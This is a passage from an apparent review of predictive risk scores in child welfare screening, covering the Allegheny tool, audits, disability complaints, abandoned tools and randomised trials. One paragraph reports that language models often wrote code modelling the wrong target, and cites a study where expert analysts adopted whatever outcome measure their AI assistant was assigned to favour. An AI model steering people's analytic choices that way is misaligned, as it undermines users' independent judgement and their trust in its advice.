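Allegheny County has advised other agencies, and several have adopted similar models, including Douglas, Larimer and Arapahoe counties in Colorado. Northampton County, also in Pennsylvania, has a screening model. Most places have less data than Allegheny. The score in the field experiment *Better Together?* (2025) also runs from 1 to 20, but it is based only on past child welfare records, which about 30% of the children did not have.

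In September 2016, the Los Angeles County Board of Supervisors asked for a review of SDM and of alternatives to it, including predictive analytics. Michael Nash, a retired judge who ran the county's Office of Child Protection, responded with *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics* (Nash, 2017). *Risk Stratification Methodology Report* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that the county later tried out. The model marks investigations that need closer attention from a supervisor, so the score comes after the decision to investigate.

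Allegheny County later returned to something like the New Zealand idea. By September 2020 it was using a second model for Hello Baby, a voluntary prevention programme for families with newborns (Centre for Social Data Analytics, *Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County*, 2020). The model's score can lead to an offer of help before anyone has reported the family.

In 2021, the American Civil Liberties Union counted 26 states that had considered predictive tools in child welfare and 11 that were using them. Those totals cover tools for any purpose, not only screening. They are now out of date because Oregon has stopped using its tool and the ten federal grants of 2026 are paying for new ones. In its 2024 summary, Allegheny County says only that "several" states and counties use such aids, but it estimates that about two thirds of states use some version of SDM's risk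 assessment.

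## What predictive scores measure: audits and withdrawn tools, 2017 to 2026

Allegheny County's developers needed an outcome that the county had recorded thousands of times, so they built the AFST to predict court-ordered removal. The county tells the public that the score concerns harm to a child, but critics say it mostly predicts what the agency will do. Researchers have examined how the tool's design raises some families' scores, and several agencies have dropped similar tools.

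### Removal as a stand-in for harm

The critics' argument has five steps:

1. A model estimates whatever outcome its developers gave it to learn from. For the AFST this is removal within two years.
2. A removal happens only if someone reports the family, the county investigates, the agency asks for custody and a judge agrees.
3. The people who make these decisions respond to danger, but also to other things, such as how closely teachers and police watch a family, or what a caseworker thinks of the parents.
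4. Software that searches for any pattern linked to removal will pick up these influences along with danger, and the data don't show which is which.
5. Once screeners use the score, it affects whom the county investigates. Some of those investigations end in removals, which developers may then use to train the next version.

In ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, Sarah Morris, a Denver attorney who works with Colorado's office for parents' lawyers, describes the last step as a feedback loop in which the tool is "processing its own process".

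The first two steps are facts about how the tool and the courts work. The developers concede much of the rest. Vaithianathan and colleagues wrote in 2019 that true rates of maltreatment are very hard to determine, and that there are "valid concerns" that such models predict the system's response instead of the underlying risk. The dispute is over how large the other influences are. The five steps show that the score reflects the agency's habits as well as danger. It can still contain information about danger, because many of the children whom courts remove were unsafe.

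The developers reply, among other things, that a removal requires a judge. Their second version predicts only safety problems serious enough to lead to a court-ordered placement, so one hostile caseworker can't create the outcome alone. Neither the judge nor the investigator sees the score, which weakens the feedback loop but doesn't eliminate it, because the score still affects whether an investigator visits at all. The judge also hears only the cases the agency brings, largely on facts the agency collected.

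The other reply relies on hospital records, which come from outside the child protection system. Across all children, injuries were more common after high-risk referrals than after others. The developers also split the result by race. The figures below are odds ratios, so 1 means the odds of a hospital visit were the same for high-risk referrals as for others.

| Reason for the hospital visit | Black children | Other children |
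|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.30 | 2.23 |

Suppose that 2% of children without the high-risk label later had an abusive injury. Then about 2.5% of high-risk Black children would have one, and about 3.2% of other high-risk children. The score is only loosely related to injury, and more loosely for Black children. We would expect this if removals of Black children depended more on factors other than danger, but it could also happen if families of different races used the hospital differently. The table can't separate the two explanations. Hospital records aren't fully independent of the child welfare system, since doctors must report suspected abuse and may know that a family already has a caseworker.

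The county also relies on the ethical review by Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill. According to Allegheny County DHS, they found the tool ethically appropriate mainly because it was more accurate than the alternatives. Accuracy here meant success in predicting new reports and removals, so their conclusion will carry less weight with anyone who doubts that removal is a good measure of harm.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

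Even if removal were a perfect measure, the records would be incomplete because the county, like an agency choosing a foster home, learns only how the option it chose turned out. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a county receives reports on 100 families in which the mother has untreated depression and 100 in which separated parents are fighting over custody, then counts new reports about each group over the next two years.

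| Type of family | Investigated | Of these, new report | Not investigated | Of these, new report | New reports overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 80 | 8 | 20 | 10 | 18% |
| Custody dispute | 20 | 5 | 80 | 20 | 25% |

A model fitted to all 200 families will rank the custody disputes as riskier. Yet among the families that the county left alone, half of those with a depressed mother had a new report, compared with a quarter of the others. Perhaps investigators got the mothers into treatment and it worked. A screener who followed the model would stop visiting the families who gained most from a visit. Nobody knows how the 80 investigated mothers would have done without a visit, or how many of the ten new reports among the other 20 a visit would have prevented.

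Amanda Coston and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019), using child welfare screening as their main application. The developers should first fix the decision they want to know about, for example screening out, and then estimate the risk under that decision alone. In symbols,

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0].

X stands for the facts on file, T is 1 if the county investigated and 0 if it didn't, Y is the recorded outcome, and Y(0) is the outcome without an investigation. The left side is the quantity the screener needs. A computer can calculate the right side because it uses only families that the county didn't investigate. In the example, the right side is 50% for the depressed mothers and 25% for the custody disputes.

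Weighting the families gives the same answer. Screeners left alone one in five depressed mothers, so each of those 20 counts as five, and their ten new reports become 50 out of 100.

Both routes need two assumptions. Among families with the same facts on file, the choice to investigate must be unrelated to how the family would have fared without an investigation. This fails if a screener decided not to investigate a mother because the caller said her sister had moved in to help, and nobody recorded it. The county must also have left some families of every kind uninvestigated. If screeners investigate every report about a newborn, the records can't show how newborns fare without an investigation.

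The AFST's first version partly followed this principle, because the developers fitted its re-referral model to children whom the county had screened out. When the county dropped that model in 2018, it lost its only estimate of what happens to families it screens out. The remaining score estimates the chance of a removal if the county investigates. For the second version, Vaithianathan and colleagues used 45,801 of their 82,211 records, because the county had screened out the rest. Screeners now see scores for calls like the excluded ones too, although nobody knows how many of those would have led to a removal if the county had investigated.

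This problem is easy to overlook, whether an analyst or software writes the code. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, six in August 2026 and then five newer ones available in September. They described a prediction task, listed the variables, supplied ten example rows and asked for code. They checked whether the code estimated the outcome that would occur without intervention. The table gives the share of answers that did so when the prompt contained no hint.

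| Setting | Six models tested in August 2026 | Five newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% |
| Employment | 20% | 78% |

In 57% of the newer models' child welfare answers, the explanation mentioned that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the code didn't account for this. Such a warning is still useful to an analyst who reads it. When the prompt named the target, the assumption and the method, 99% to 100% of answers were right. The newer models also got nearly everything right when the prompt only described the intervention and how staff would use the predictions.

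This is encouraging for agencies with a careful analyst. However, Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI assistant had been randomly assigned to favour. Zhang and Coston also tested only the flaw that can be fixed in code, by leaving out the families who received the other decision. No such fix exists for an outcome that measures the wrong thing, and they say that stand-in outcomes need separate study.

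### The ACLU's audit of the AFST

Marissa Gerchick and colleagues published the ACLU's audit in 2023. Allegheny County had given them anonymised records of referrals from 2010 to 2014, the weights for several versions of the tool, and three months of live data from early 2021. They mostly analysed the version in use in July 2021. They argue that choices that look technical determine which families get a high score, and that these choices therefore amount to policy that no elected body debated.

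One such choice is to give the whole household the highest score of any child in it. Gerchick and colleagues imagine a report about a five-year-old who scores 5 and whose siblings, aged 10 and 15, score 10 and 18. The screener sees the "high-risk" message even though the child the caller was worried about has a low score. The county argues that it must assess every child on a referral anyway, and the developers called the labelling of particular children as victims "somewhat arbitrary".

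Household scoring also widens the gap between races. When each child has a separate score, similar shares of Black and other families fall into most of the 20 bands. Under the county's household rules, 33% of Black households in the test data would have been labeled high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. (A household counts as Black here if the county recorded anyone on the referral as Black.) Gerchick and colleagues found higher scores for Black households than for other households of the same size, so household size doesn't explain the gap. The gap was widest in referrals with five or more people, at 47.4% compared with 30%.

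The 20 bands cause another problem. A score only ranks a child against others, who in 2021 were still children referred between 2010 and 2014, but a screener may read 20 out of 20 as near certainty. In an earlier analysis cited in the audit, courts removed fewer than half of the children with the top score. A tiny difference in probability can also decide whether a child gets the high-risk label, as with the cut-offs on scored forms.

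The developers tested the tool's accuracy one child at a time, but screeners receive one result per household. Gerchick and colleagues recalculated the accuracy in six ways, using different combinations of household and individual scores and outcomes. The tool often did best when they measured it as the developers had. When they measured it in ways closer to how screeners use it, the tool sometimes had a lower AUC and more false alarms. They also tested how well the score ranks children of different races against one another, which separate AUCs for each race don't measure. The tool did significantly worse for Black families on this test.

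The audit also focuses on the records used to calculate the score. Several variables record whether anyone in the household has ever been in a given system, however long ago. A parent who spent a night in the county jail 15 years earlier is permanently flagged, even if no conviction followed.

| "Ever" record in the household | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| County jail | 65% | 40% |
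| Juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| At least one public benefits programme | 97% | 80% |

The version that Gerchick and colleagues examined no longer used some of the benefits variables, but it did use three variables on treatment for mental health or addiction. They found pairs of people whose records differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had a history of such treatment. That history raised the score by up to three points. The county has records only of publicly funded treatment, so a parent who pays a private therapist for the same condition gets no added points.

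Gerchick and colleagues then rebuilt the model without these groups of variables. Removing the juvenile probation variables and the "ever" variables separately lowered the AUC from 0.739 to 0.737 in each case, which means two more mistakes in every thousand comparisons between a removed child and one who stayed home. Removing all the disputed groups lowered it by less than 0.01. If two models are about equally accurate and one leaves out a parent's jail record, the county has to choose between them on grounds other than accuracy.

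That is a good argument, with two qualifications. First, the AUC averages over every child, but the county's rule applies only to the highest scores, so a small fall in the AUC could hide a larger loss of accuracy among those scores. The county could check this by counting how many later removals each model flags. Second, removing the "ever" variables narrowed the racial gap only a little, from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points in referrals of five or more people. Most of the gap comes from the remaining variables, or from combining the children's scores.

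The developers excluded criminal history, ZIP codes and other geographic data from the Los Angeles model to address fears of racial bias, according to *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*, a March 2023 Associated Press story in Youth Today. They kept using these variables in Allegheny County.

The ACLU's team asked Allegheny County for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none by publication. A county spokesman also declined to answer the Associated Press's detailed questions about the critique. The county's general defence is that the tool uses only data its workers could already look up. Its *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* adds that the fair comparison is with screening without a tool, and that evaluations found smaller racial gaps after the tool was introduced.

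### The disability complaints

The treatment variables raise a legal question too, because the Americans with Disabilities Act bars state and local governments from discriminating against disabled people, and many mental health conditions count as disabilities. Robyn Powell, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, told the ABA Journal that the Act rules out screening criteria that single out disabled people. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the AFST's developers, replied that she knew of no child welfare risk assessment, on paper or computerised, that leaves out parents' mental health and substance use. Her point is fair, and the SDM form described earlier gives a point for recent drug or alcohol problems, but how common the practice is doesn't settle whether it is legal.

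*An AI algorithm designed for child welfare* (Ho and Burke, 2023) quotes the county defending the disability data as "predictive of the outcomes". The outcome is removal, and a 2012 federal report noted that parents with psychiatric or intellectual disabilities lost custody in as many as 80% of cases. If agencies remove these parents' children more readily, disability will predict removal whether or not the children are in more danger. Traci LaLiberte, an expert on child welfare and disability at the University of Minnesota, says there is no evidence that disabled parents harm their children at higher rates. The county has also said that disabled children are more likely to suffer abuse or neglect, but it would be a mistake to use a claim about children's disabilities against a disabled parent.

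One family's case made these questions public. Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who both have intellectual disabilities, took their seven-month-old daughter to hospital in October 2021 because she was refusing her bottle. Doctors treated her for dehydration and malnutrition. A caller to the state hotline then reported that the parents had intellectual disabilities and were struggling to feed her often enough. According to the parents' lawsuit, a supervisor's request for emergency custody also mentioned that they "appear to have intellectual disabilities" (Ward, 2024, *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby*). The county placed the girl in foster care.

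The disabilities weren't the only reason on file, since any agency would want to know why a baby was malnourished. But the case shows how a removal can partly reflect what officials believed about the parents, and it would appear in a dataset like any other removal.

The county wouldn't disclose a score, so it is unknown whether the AFST affected the Hackneys' case. Their lawyer, Robin Frank, says a caseworker told them, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." County rules don't let caseworkers see the score, so either someone broke the rules, the caseworker was guessing, or the family misunderstood. The hotline caller had mentioned the disabilities, so staff didn't need a model to learn of them.

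Frank filed a complaint with the US Justice Department in October 2022. According to Ho and Burke, civil rights attorneys there had urged people to submit complaints about the tool. Frank says the department formally opened an investigation in February 2023. The department declined to comment, and no finding has become public. The advocacy group NCCPR (2026) wrote in April that it didn't know whether the inquiry was continuing and doubted that it was.

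The Hackneys sued the county and several of its staff in 2024. The suit alleges that officials conspired to end the couple's parental rights because of their disabilities. On 31 March 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case (WPXI, 2026). By then a foster family had legal custody of the girl. NCCPR expects the algorithm to be "on trial" too if the case isn't settled, but a court could decide the whole case without considering any score.

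### Risks that the system creates

Nearly all the disputed variables describe the family. In *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems*, Saxena, Moon and Guha (2023) analysed caseworkers' case notes to see what such variables leave out. They used topic modelling, in which software finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same notes, and people then read the notes to interpret each group.

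They concluded that child welfare agencies themselves put families at considerable risk. Caseworkers watched parents too closely, and parents had little say in decisions about their families. A model that contains only the parents' characteristics will attribute the effects of the agency's actions to the parents. For example, if a mother misses three appointments because the agency scheduled them during her shifts, her file shows the missed appointments but not the reason.

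They also found that risk changes during a case, as protective circumstances come and go and the agency's own procedures intervene. Saxena's *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector* (2022) goes further, arguing that any estimate of risk at a single point in time will give biased predictions. That seems too strong, because a screener has to decide on the day of the call, and an estimate for that day can be good. The objection is much stronger against an agency that still relies on that estimate a year later.

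Saxena and colleagues warn against training future models on case notes, which record things that no database has a field for but also carry their writers' biases. NCCPR describes an experiment in Poland that supports their warning. More than 400 caseworkers read a summary of the same facts about one family, written in either a professional's voice or a family member's. Those who read the professional's version judged the family more harshly. Software trained on professionals' notes would presumably pick up the same slant.

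The notes can still help with less ambitious tasks. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested language tools on the notes of a large Canadian agency to track families' progress towards the goals in their service plans. The tools might be able to point out gaps in the work, but they failed on cases where the direction of progress depended on a social worker's judgement, which is where staff most wanted help.

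### Tools that agencies dropped

Illinois, Los Angeles County and Oregon shut down predictive programmes for more varied reasons than the two Saxena and Guha give, which are worse results for families and increased racial bias.

Illinois used a system called Rapid Safety Feedback to estimate a child's chance of death or serious injury. In December 2017, the Chicago Tribune reported that the state was ending the program. The software had given more than 4,100 children a probability of 90% or more, including 369 with a probability of 100%, but it had not flagged some children who died. The agency's director said that it "didn't seem to be predicting much". The probabilities were very badly calibrated, because far fewer than 4,100 of those children were going to die or suffer serious injury.

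Los Angeles County tested and then dropped an early model, AURA, that also aimed to predict the worst outcomes, such as deaths and near-deaths. In a test on past cases, it correctly flagged 171 cases and raised 3,829 false alarms, so about 4% of its flags were right.

Illinois and Los Angeles had chosen to predict outcomes much closer to harm than removal is, as the AFST's critics ask. But these outcomes are so rare that even a good model would produce mostly false alarms. Allegheny's developers considered predicting deaths and near-deaths but decided there were too few cases. Developers therefore have to choose between an outcome that is common enough to predict but depends on the agency and one that is closer to harm but too rare.

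Oregon's tool, which was related to the AFST, used the child's race as a variable and then applied a "fairness correction" to the result. The state stopped using it in June 2022 over concerns about equity, two months after an Associated Press investigation raised the possibility of racial bias in such tools. The investigation focused on Allegheny County, so it was at most indirect evidence about Oregon's model. Hotline workers went back to a structured checklist from the SDM family.

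In England, a research centre called What Works for Children's Social Care tested the method before any council relied on it. With four local authorities, it built eight models that predicted outcomes such as a child's case becoming more serious. It set a standard for success in advance, whereas Allegheny's developers reported no such standard. In *Machine Learning in Children's Services: Does It Work?* (2020), the centre reported that none of the eight models met it. On average, six out of ten children whom the models flagged did not go on to have the outcome, and the models missed four out of five of those who did. The AFST's second version caught a little over half of the referrals that ended in removal, but that doesn't prove it is a better model, because the outcomes, the populations and the amount of linked data were all different.

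In *Failing Our Youngest*, the Danish researchers Moreau, Sinatra and Sekara (2024) audited Decision Support, a tool meant to help caseworkers assess reports about children. They found that its scores were inconsistent and that it discriminated by age. They also found information leakage, meaning that a model had access during development to information it wouldn't have for a new case, which makes its accuracy look better than it is. The AFST's first version had a problem of this kind because its developers put siblings in both the training and the test data. The Danish team advised against using algorithms of this type in child protection at all.

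Japan's Children and Families Agency spent about a billion yen on a system to advise whether officials should take a child into temporary custody. Developers trained it on some 5,000 records. An official would answer 91 questions, and the software would return a score from 0 to 100. The Yomiuri Shimbun reported in March 2025 that the agency had tried it on 100 past cases and that staff at child guidance centres judged 62 of the scores wrong. The questions covered whether a child had an injury but not how bad it was. The agency put off the launch. Its test measured how well the scores agreed with experienced officials' judgement, so it couldn't show whether the officials or the software were right about the children.

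## Tests of scores in real screening decisions, 2018 to 2026

To find out whether a score improves decisions, researchers have to compare what workers do with and without it, and then see what happens to the children. Japan's agency instead asked officials whether scores for old cases looked right. The comparison is hard in Allegheny County because every screener there got the AFST at the same time, in August 2016. Studies of the county therefore compare decisions before and after the launch, and other changes in those years can be mistaken for effects of the tool. Agencies in Colorado and in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, have since run randomised trials, in which chance decides whether workers see the score.

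Before Allegheny County launched its screening model, its screeners investigated almost half of the referrals that the model rated lowest-risk and screened out one in four of those it rated highest-risk, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). This gave the county some reason to think its screeners needed help, although some of their disagreements with the model may have been sensible.

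### Wrong scores in the first year

Chouldechova and colleagues (2018) found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of the new tool's "mandatory" screen-ins. Screeners also gave each case their own ratings, from 1 to 3 for risk and from 1 to 3 for the severity of the safety threat. Their decisions followed the product of those two ratings more closely than they followed the tool's score.

The score had some influence on screening decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) compared decisions from 2015 and 2016 with those from the tool's first months, and found that decisions matched families' two-year risk of removal more closely after the launch.

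During the first year, a software fault caused the system to display wrong scores for some referrals. The researchers compared screeners' decisions with both the displayed scores and the correct ones. The decisions matched the correct scores more closely, although the screeners had never seen them.

The county takes this as evidence that its staff find the score useful without relying on it too much. The pattern is reassuring, but it doesn't show that screeners noticed the errors, because screeners who ignored the score would produce it too. A correct score summarises a family's file, which screeners can read. If a mother has five earlier reports, the correct score will probably be high, and a screener who never looks at it may still want an investigation. The before-and-after comparison suggests that screeners did pay some attention to the score, so they probably combined it with the file,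 and reading the file made up for some of the errors.

### The two Stanford evaluations

The county hired Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University to evaluate the tool twice. For the 2019 evaluation, they used an interrupted time series, plotting the trend in an outcome before the launch and looking for a jump or a bend afterwards. Racial gaps narrowed, but the tool and the policies around it "may have slightly decreased accuracy" on one measure, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019).

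In the second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared outcomes over six months for about 31,000 children from before the launch, mostly referred between January 2015 and July 2016, and about 20,000 referred between October 2019 and March 2021. They adjusted for the children's age, sex, race and risk score. They also looked at abuse reports, which the county must investigate whatever the score. If an outcome changed just as much for those reports, the tool probably didn't cause the change. The results below come from the county's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2023).

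| Outcome | Reports where screeners use the score | Abuse reports, where they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an investigation | Up 2 percentage points | Always 100% |
| Chance that an investigation leads to an open case | Down 20% | Down 18.4% |
| New report within six months | Down | Up |
| Removal within six months | Down | Down by less, and not statistically significant |
| Black–white gap in opening cases | 92% smaller | 15% smaller |

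In the second row, the number of open cases fell by a fifth with the tool and by nearly as much where nobody used it. Without the comparison group, the county might have thought that the tool had caused the whole fall. The overall rate of investigation hardly changed, but the county investigated fewer low-scoring children and substantially more high-scoring ones.

The fall in new reports looks more like an effect of the tool, because new reports rose in the comparison group. But the later period includes the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have affected the two kinds of report differently. Relatives made 17% of the reports that screeners score and 7% of the abuse reports, according to figures in Rittenhouse and colleagues, so losing contact with relatives would matter more for the scored reports.

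The county's summary also reports that the racial gap in removals fell by 100% and the gap in investigations by 32%. Neither reduction was statistically significant, so chance could explain them. The narrowing of the gap in opening cases was significant, and it is the one the comparison group supports.

### The racial gap before and after the launch

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied racial gaps using 79,725 referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. Two of the three researchers had developed the tool. Before its launch, the county investigated referrals involving a Black child 10.9 percentage points more often than those involving white children and no Black child. After the launch, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Some of the original gap reflected differences in the referrals. Among referrals with similar allegations, callers, children and scores, the gap was 6.4 points before the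 launch and 3.1 points smaller after it.

The change was largest for referrals that scored 18 to 20. A 2023 version of the study reported that their gap fell from 10.6 points to 1.8, and the county quoted this in its 2024 summary. The version published in July 2026 gives a smaller reduction of 6.0 points, or 65%, which implies that the gap fell from about 9 points to about 3.

The gap narrowed at least partly, and probably mostly, because the county investigated more white families rather than fewer Black families. The software sends most referrals in this group to investigation by default, and after the launch the county investigated high-scoring referrals more often. Whether this was an improvement depends on whether the extra investigations helped the children.

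The researchers tried to check this by counting two kinds of error: misses, in which the county screened out a referral and a child on it entered foster care within six months, and unnecessary investigations, in which the county substantiated no allegation.

| Share of referrals | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
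| Unnecessary investigations | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Both errors became rarer for both groups. Investigations without a finding became more common among abuse reports, so a general trend doesn't explain the improvement. But misses can fall without any child becoming safer. Only a screened-out referral can count as a miss, so the count drops if the county investigates more high-scoring families and removes the same children it would have removed anyway.

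The overall racial gap fell sharply in the year of the launch and then partly returned, but the reduction among high-scoring referrals lasted. Variation among screeners also fell. Of the 29 screeners who handled at least 20 calls in each period, several had very large racial gaps before the launch, and fewer did afterwards.

The gap in removals within three months narrowed by 1.7 points, or 48%, which is significant only at the lenient 10% level. The estimate in the study's 2023 version was 73%. The data end only three months after the county introduced the current version of the tool, so the study mostly covers the two earlier versions.

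### People correcting the algorithm, or the reverse

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng and colleagues (2022) estimated that decisions based on the AFST alone would have led to investigations of Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than that of white children, and that screeners reduced this gap to 9 points. Their conclusion that screeners corrected the algorithm seems to conflict with that of Rittenhouse and colleagues, who credit the algorithm with making screeners more even-handed.

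Both findings can be right, because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions of screeners who had the score with those the algorithm would have made alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared them with the decisions of screeners who didn't have the score.

| Who decides | Black–white gap in investigations | Estimated by |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners without the score | 10.9 points | Rittenhouse and colleagues |
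| Screeners with the score | 7.6 points | Rittenhouse and colleagues |
| Screeners with the score | 9 points | Cheng and colleagues |
| Algorithm alone | 20 points | Cheng and colleagues |

The studies used different methods, so their figures are only roughly comparable, but they are consistent with each other. The gap was smallest when screeners had the score and could depart from it. Screeners also told Cheng and colleagues that they considered the whole case and adjusted for what the algorithm left out.

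Rittenhouse and colleagues object that using the AFST without people is purely theoretical because the county never intended it. This is a fair reason to prefer their comparison when judging the launch. But under the county's high-risk default, the score already partly determines the decision. If the county considered making that default harder to override, Cheng's comparison would be more relevant.

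### What screeners understood

Kawakami and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed the county's screeners and found that they did not know which records the tool used or how it weighted them. Training had not given them this information, so they formed their own theories, some of which were wrong. Some screeners reran the tool with slightly different information to see whether the score changed, and one asked a researcher to explain the system.

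They could still use the score sensibly. They used details of the call to work out what might have caused the reported problem, which helped them decide whether to trust the score. But some felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. They also felt that the county discounted their feedback.

An override therefore depends on more than a screener's opinion of the case. A tired screener may accept a default that a colleague on a quieter shift would challenge. We can't tell from the interviews how often this happened, but they are a reason not to assume that screeners agreed with the score whenever their decisions matched it.

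### A randomised trial with hospital records

The economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a trial in a large Colorado county, which Allegheny County's summary identifies as Larimer. They describe it in *Better Together?*, last revised in February 2026. The trial covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals between November 2020 and March 2022.

In this county, teams of about five workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. A computer randomly assigned each household to one of two groups. For one group, the team could see each child's score after hearing the report read aloud, and then discussed what to do. For the other, the software showed no score. A family that was reported again kept its original assignment. Workers did not have to use the tool, but their notes include the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

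Grimon and Mills measured outcomes with statewide hospital records, which depend less on the child welfare agency than removals or new reports do. They started counting 30 days after a family entered the trial, because an investigator may send a child to a doctor for an old problem.

| Outcome per 1,000 children | Without the score | Difference with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions with an injury | 166 | 34 fewer (−21%) | 0.068 |
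| Emergency, urgent or trauma visits | 543 | 69 fewer (−13%) | 0.112 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol | 79 | 34 fewer (−44%) | 0.063 |
| Visits with a diagnosis of maltreatment | 12 | 2 fewer (−16%) | 0.585 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect. None of these results has a p-value below 0.05, the usual standard. The 95% confidence interval for injuries, the range of effects most compatible with the data, runs from about 71 fewer admissions per 1,000 children to three more.

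The estimates are all in the same direction. Combining six types of visit into an index of harm gave a reduction of 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), about a ninth of the difference between children whom the agency removed during the trial and those whom it didn't. The researchers chose the six outcomes before the trial but not the method of combining them, and some other methods gave weaker results.

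They also found 60% fewer children in the worst-off 1%. From this they estimate that the tool prevented severe harm to about 20 children and saved $1.25 million, at a cost of about $280,000 over two years. They had not planned that analysis, so the savings are less certain than the cost.

The current version of the paper leaves out 544 children from overflow meetings, where workers didn't use the tool. The researchers also corrected a statistical error in their earlier test, which had shown a highly significant narrowing of health gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income. The estimates still suggest that those gaps roughly halved, but none of the reductions is statistically significant. Allegheny County's 2023 summary, which used an earlier version of the paper, lists the narrower gap in hospital visits as significant.

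The result on race in screening is based on 170 Black children. Without the score, workers investigated Black children with below-average scores 60 percentage points more often than other children with similar scores, but with it the rates were about the same. That change is large enough to be hard to dismiss, but some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children. The reduction across all Black children was only 13 points, and that estimate is uncertain.

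### Why workers didn't just pick the highest scores

In Larimer County, teams investigated about 30% of referrals whether or not they saw risk scores, and children with high scores were no more likely to receive a visit than children with low ones. If the scores helped, one would expect workers to investigate more of the high-scoring children.

Some children with high scores didn't need a new visit. In the previous year, the agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the top score. The law also requires workers to consider the current allegation, which the algorithm leaves out. A long family history can produce a score of 20 even when the new report doesn't concern maltreatment.

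The scores changed which children the teams chose. In a hypothetical example, ten children score 20 and a team can visit three. Without the scores, the team picks the three with the most alarming phone calls. With the scores, it looks more closely at all ten, sees that four had a visit last month, and picks three whose circumstances have just got worse.

The trial produced evidence of this kind of sorting. Investigators found an injury on about 6% of the children they visited when teams worked without the tool, and on about 11% when teams had it. Among children whom teams did not investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the group with scores, a difference significant only at the 10% level. The agency had visited neither group of these children, so the teams with scores were probably better at recognising who was safe.

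Team notes suggest how the score helped. With the score available, workers mentioned siblings or custody 4.1 percentage points more often and used words about time, such as "new" and "prior", 4.3 points more often. The researchers think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. The benefits were almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. But the trial can't rule out the simpler explanation that any number on the screen would have prompted workers to look at the history again.

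Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had automatically investigated the top-scoring 30%. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, children would have done no better than when workers used the score. The agency would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without the score. As in Allegheny County, the algorithm alone produced larger gaps than workers who could overrule it.

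### Northampton and Douglas counties

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. The score went to supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny. When they had it, more of the highest-risk children entered foster care or received services, and little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

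Fewer reports could mean that the children were safer, but the placements themselves could also reduce reports, since a neighbour won't report a mother whose child no longer lives with her. Services, however, put more professionals in touch with a family, which would tend to increase reports. A measure from outside the agency, like the Colorado hospital records, would help show whether the extra placements were right.

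Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman ran an earlier trial in Douglas County, Colorado, that randomly assigned which teams saw scores. Teams with scores spent about 5% less time on each referral and were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases. The trial was too small to detect effects on children, partly because the pandemic disrupted it. A family reported again could also go to a team with scores after first going to one without, which made the two groups less distinct.

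| | Larimer County | Northampton County | Douglas County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Grimon and Mills | Baron and colleagues | Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman |
| Decision | Whether to investigate | Which cases need closer scrutiny | Whether to investigate |
| Who saw the score | Team of about five workers | Supervisors | Team of caseworkers |
| Effect on decisions | Same number of investigations, but of different children | More placements and services at highest risk | Slightly more investigations at high risk |
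| Effect on children | 21% fewer injury admissions, not quite significant | Fewer later reports | Too small to tell |
| Effect on racial gaps | Smaller gap in investigations among low-scoring children | No evidence of widening | Not established |

### Why the effects vary

Recordings of the Douglas County meetings help explain the modest result there. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 referrals. A random subset of the referrals went to teams that could see the score. The researchers found only two decisions that a score had changed.

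In one case, the team planned to screen out a report of physical abuse because important information was missing. A score of 16 led a worker to argue that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, the team planned to take no action on an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, it alerted the colleagues handling that referral.

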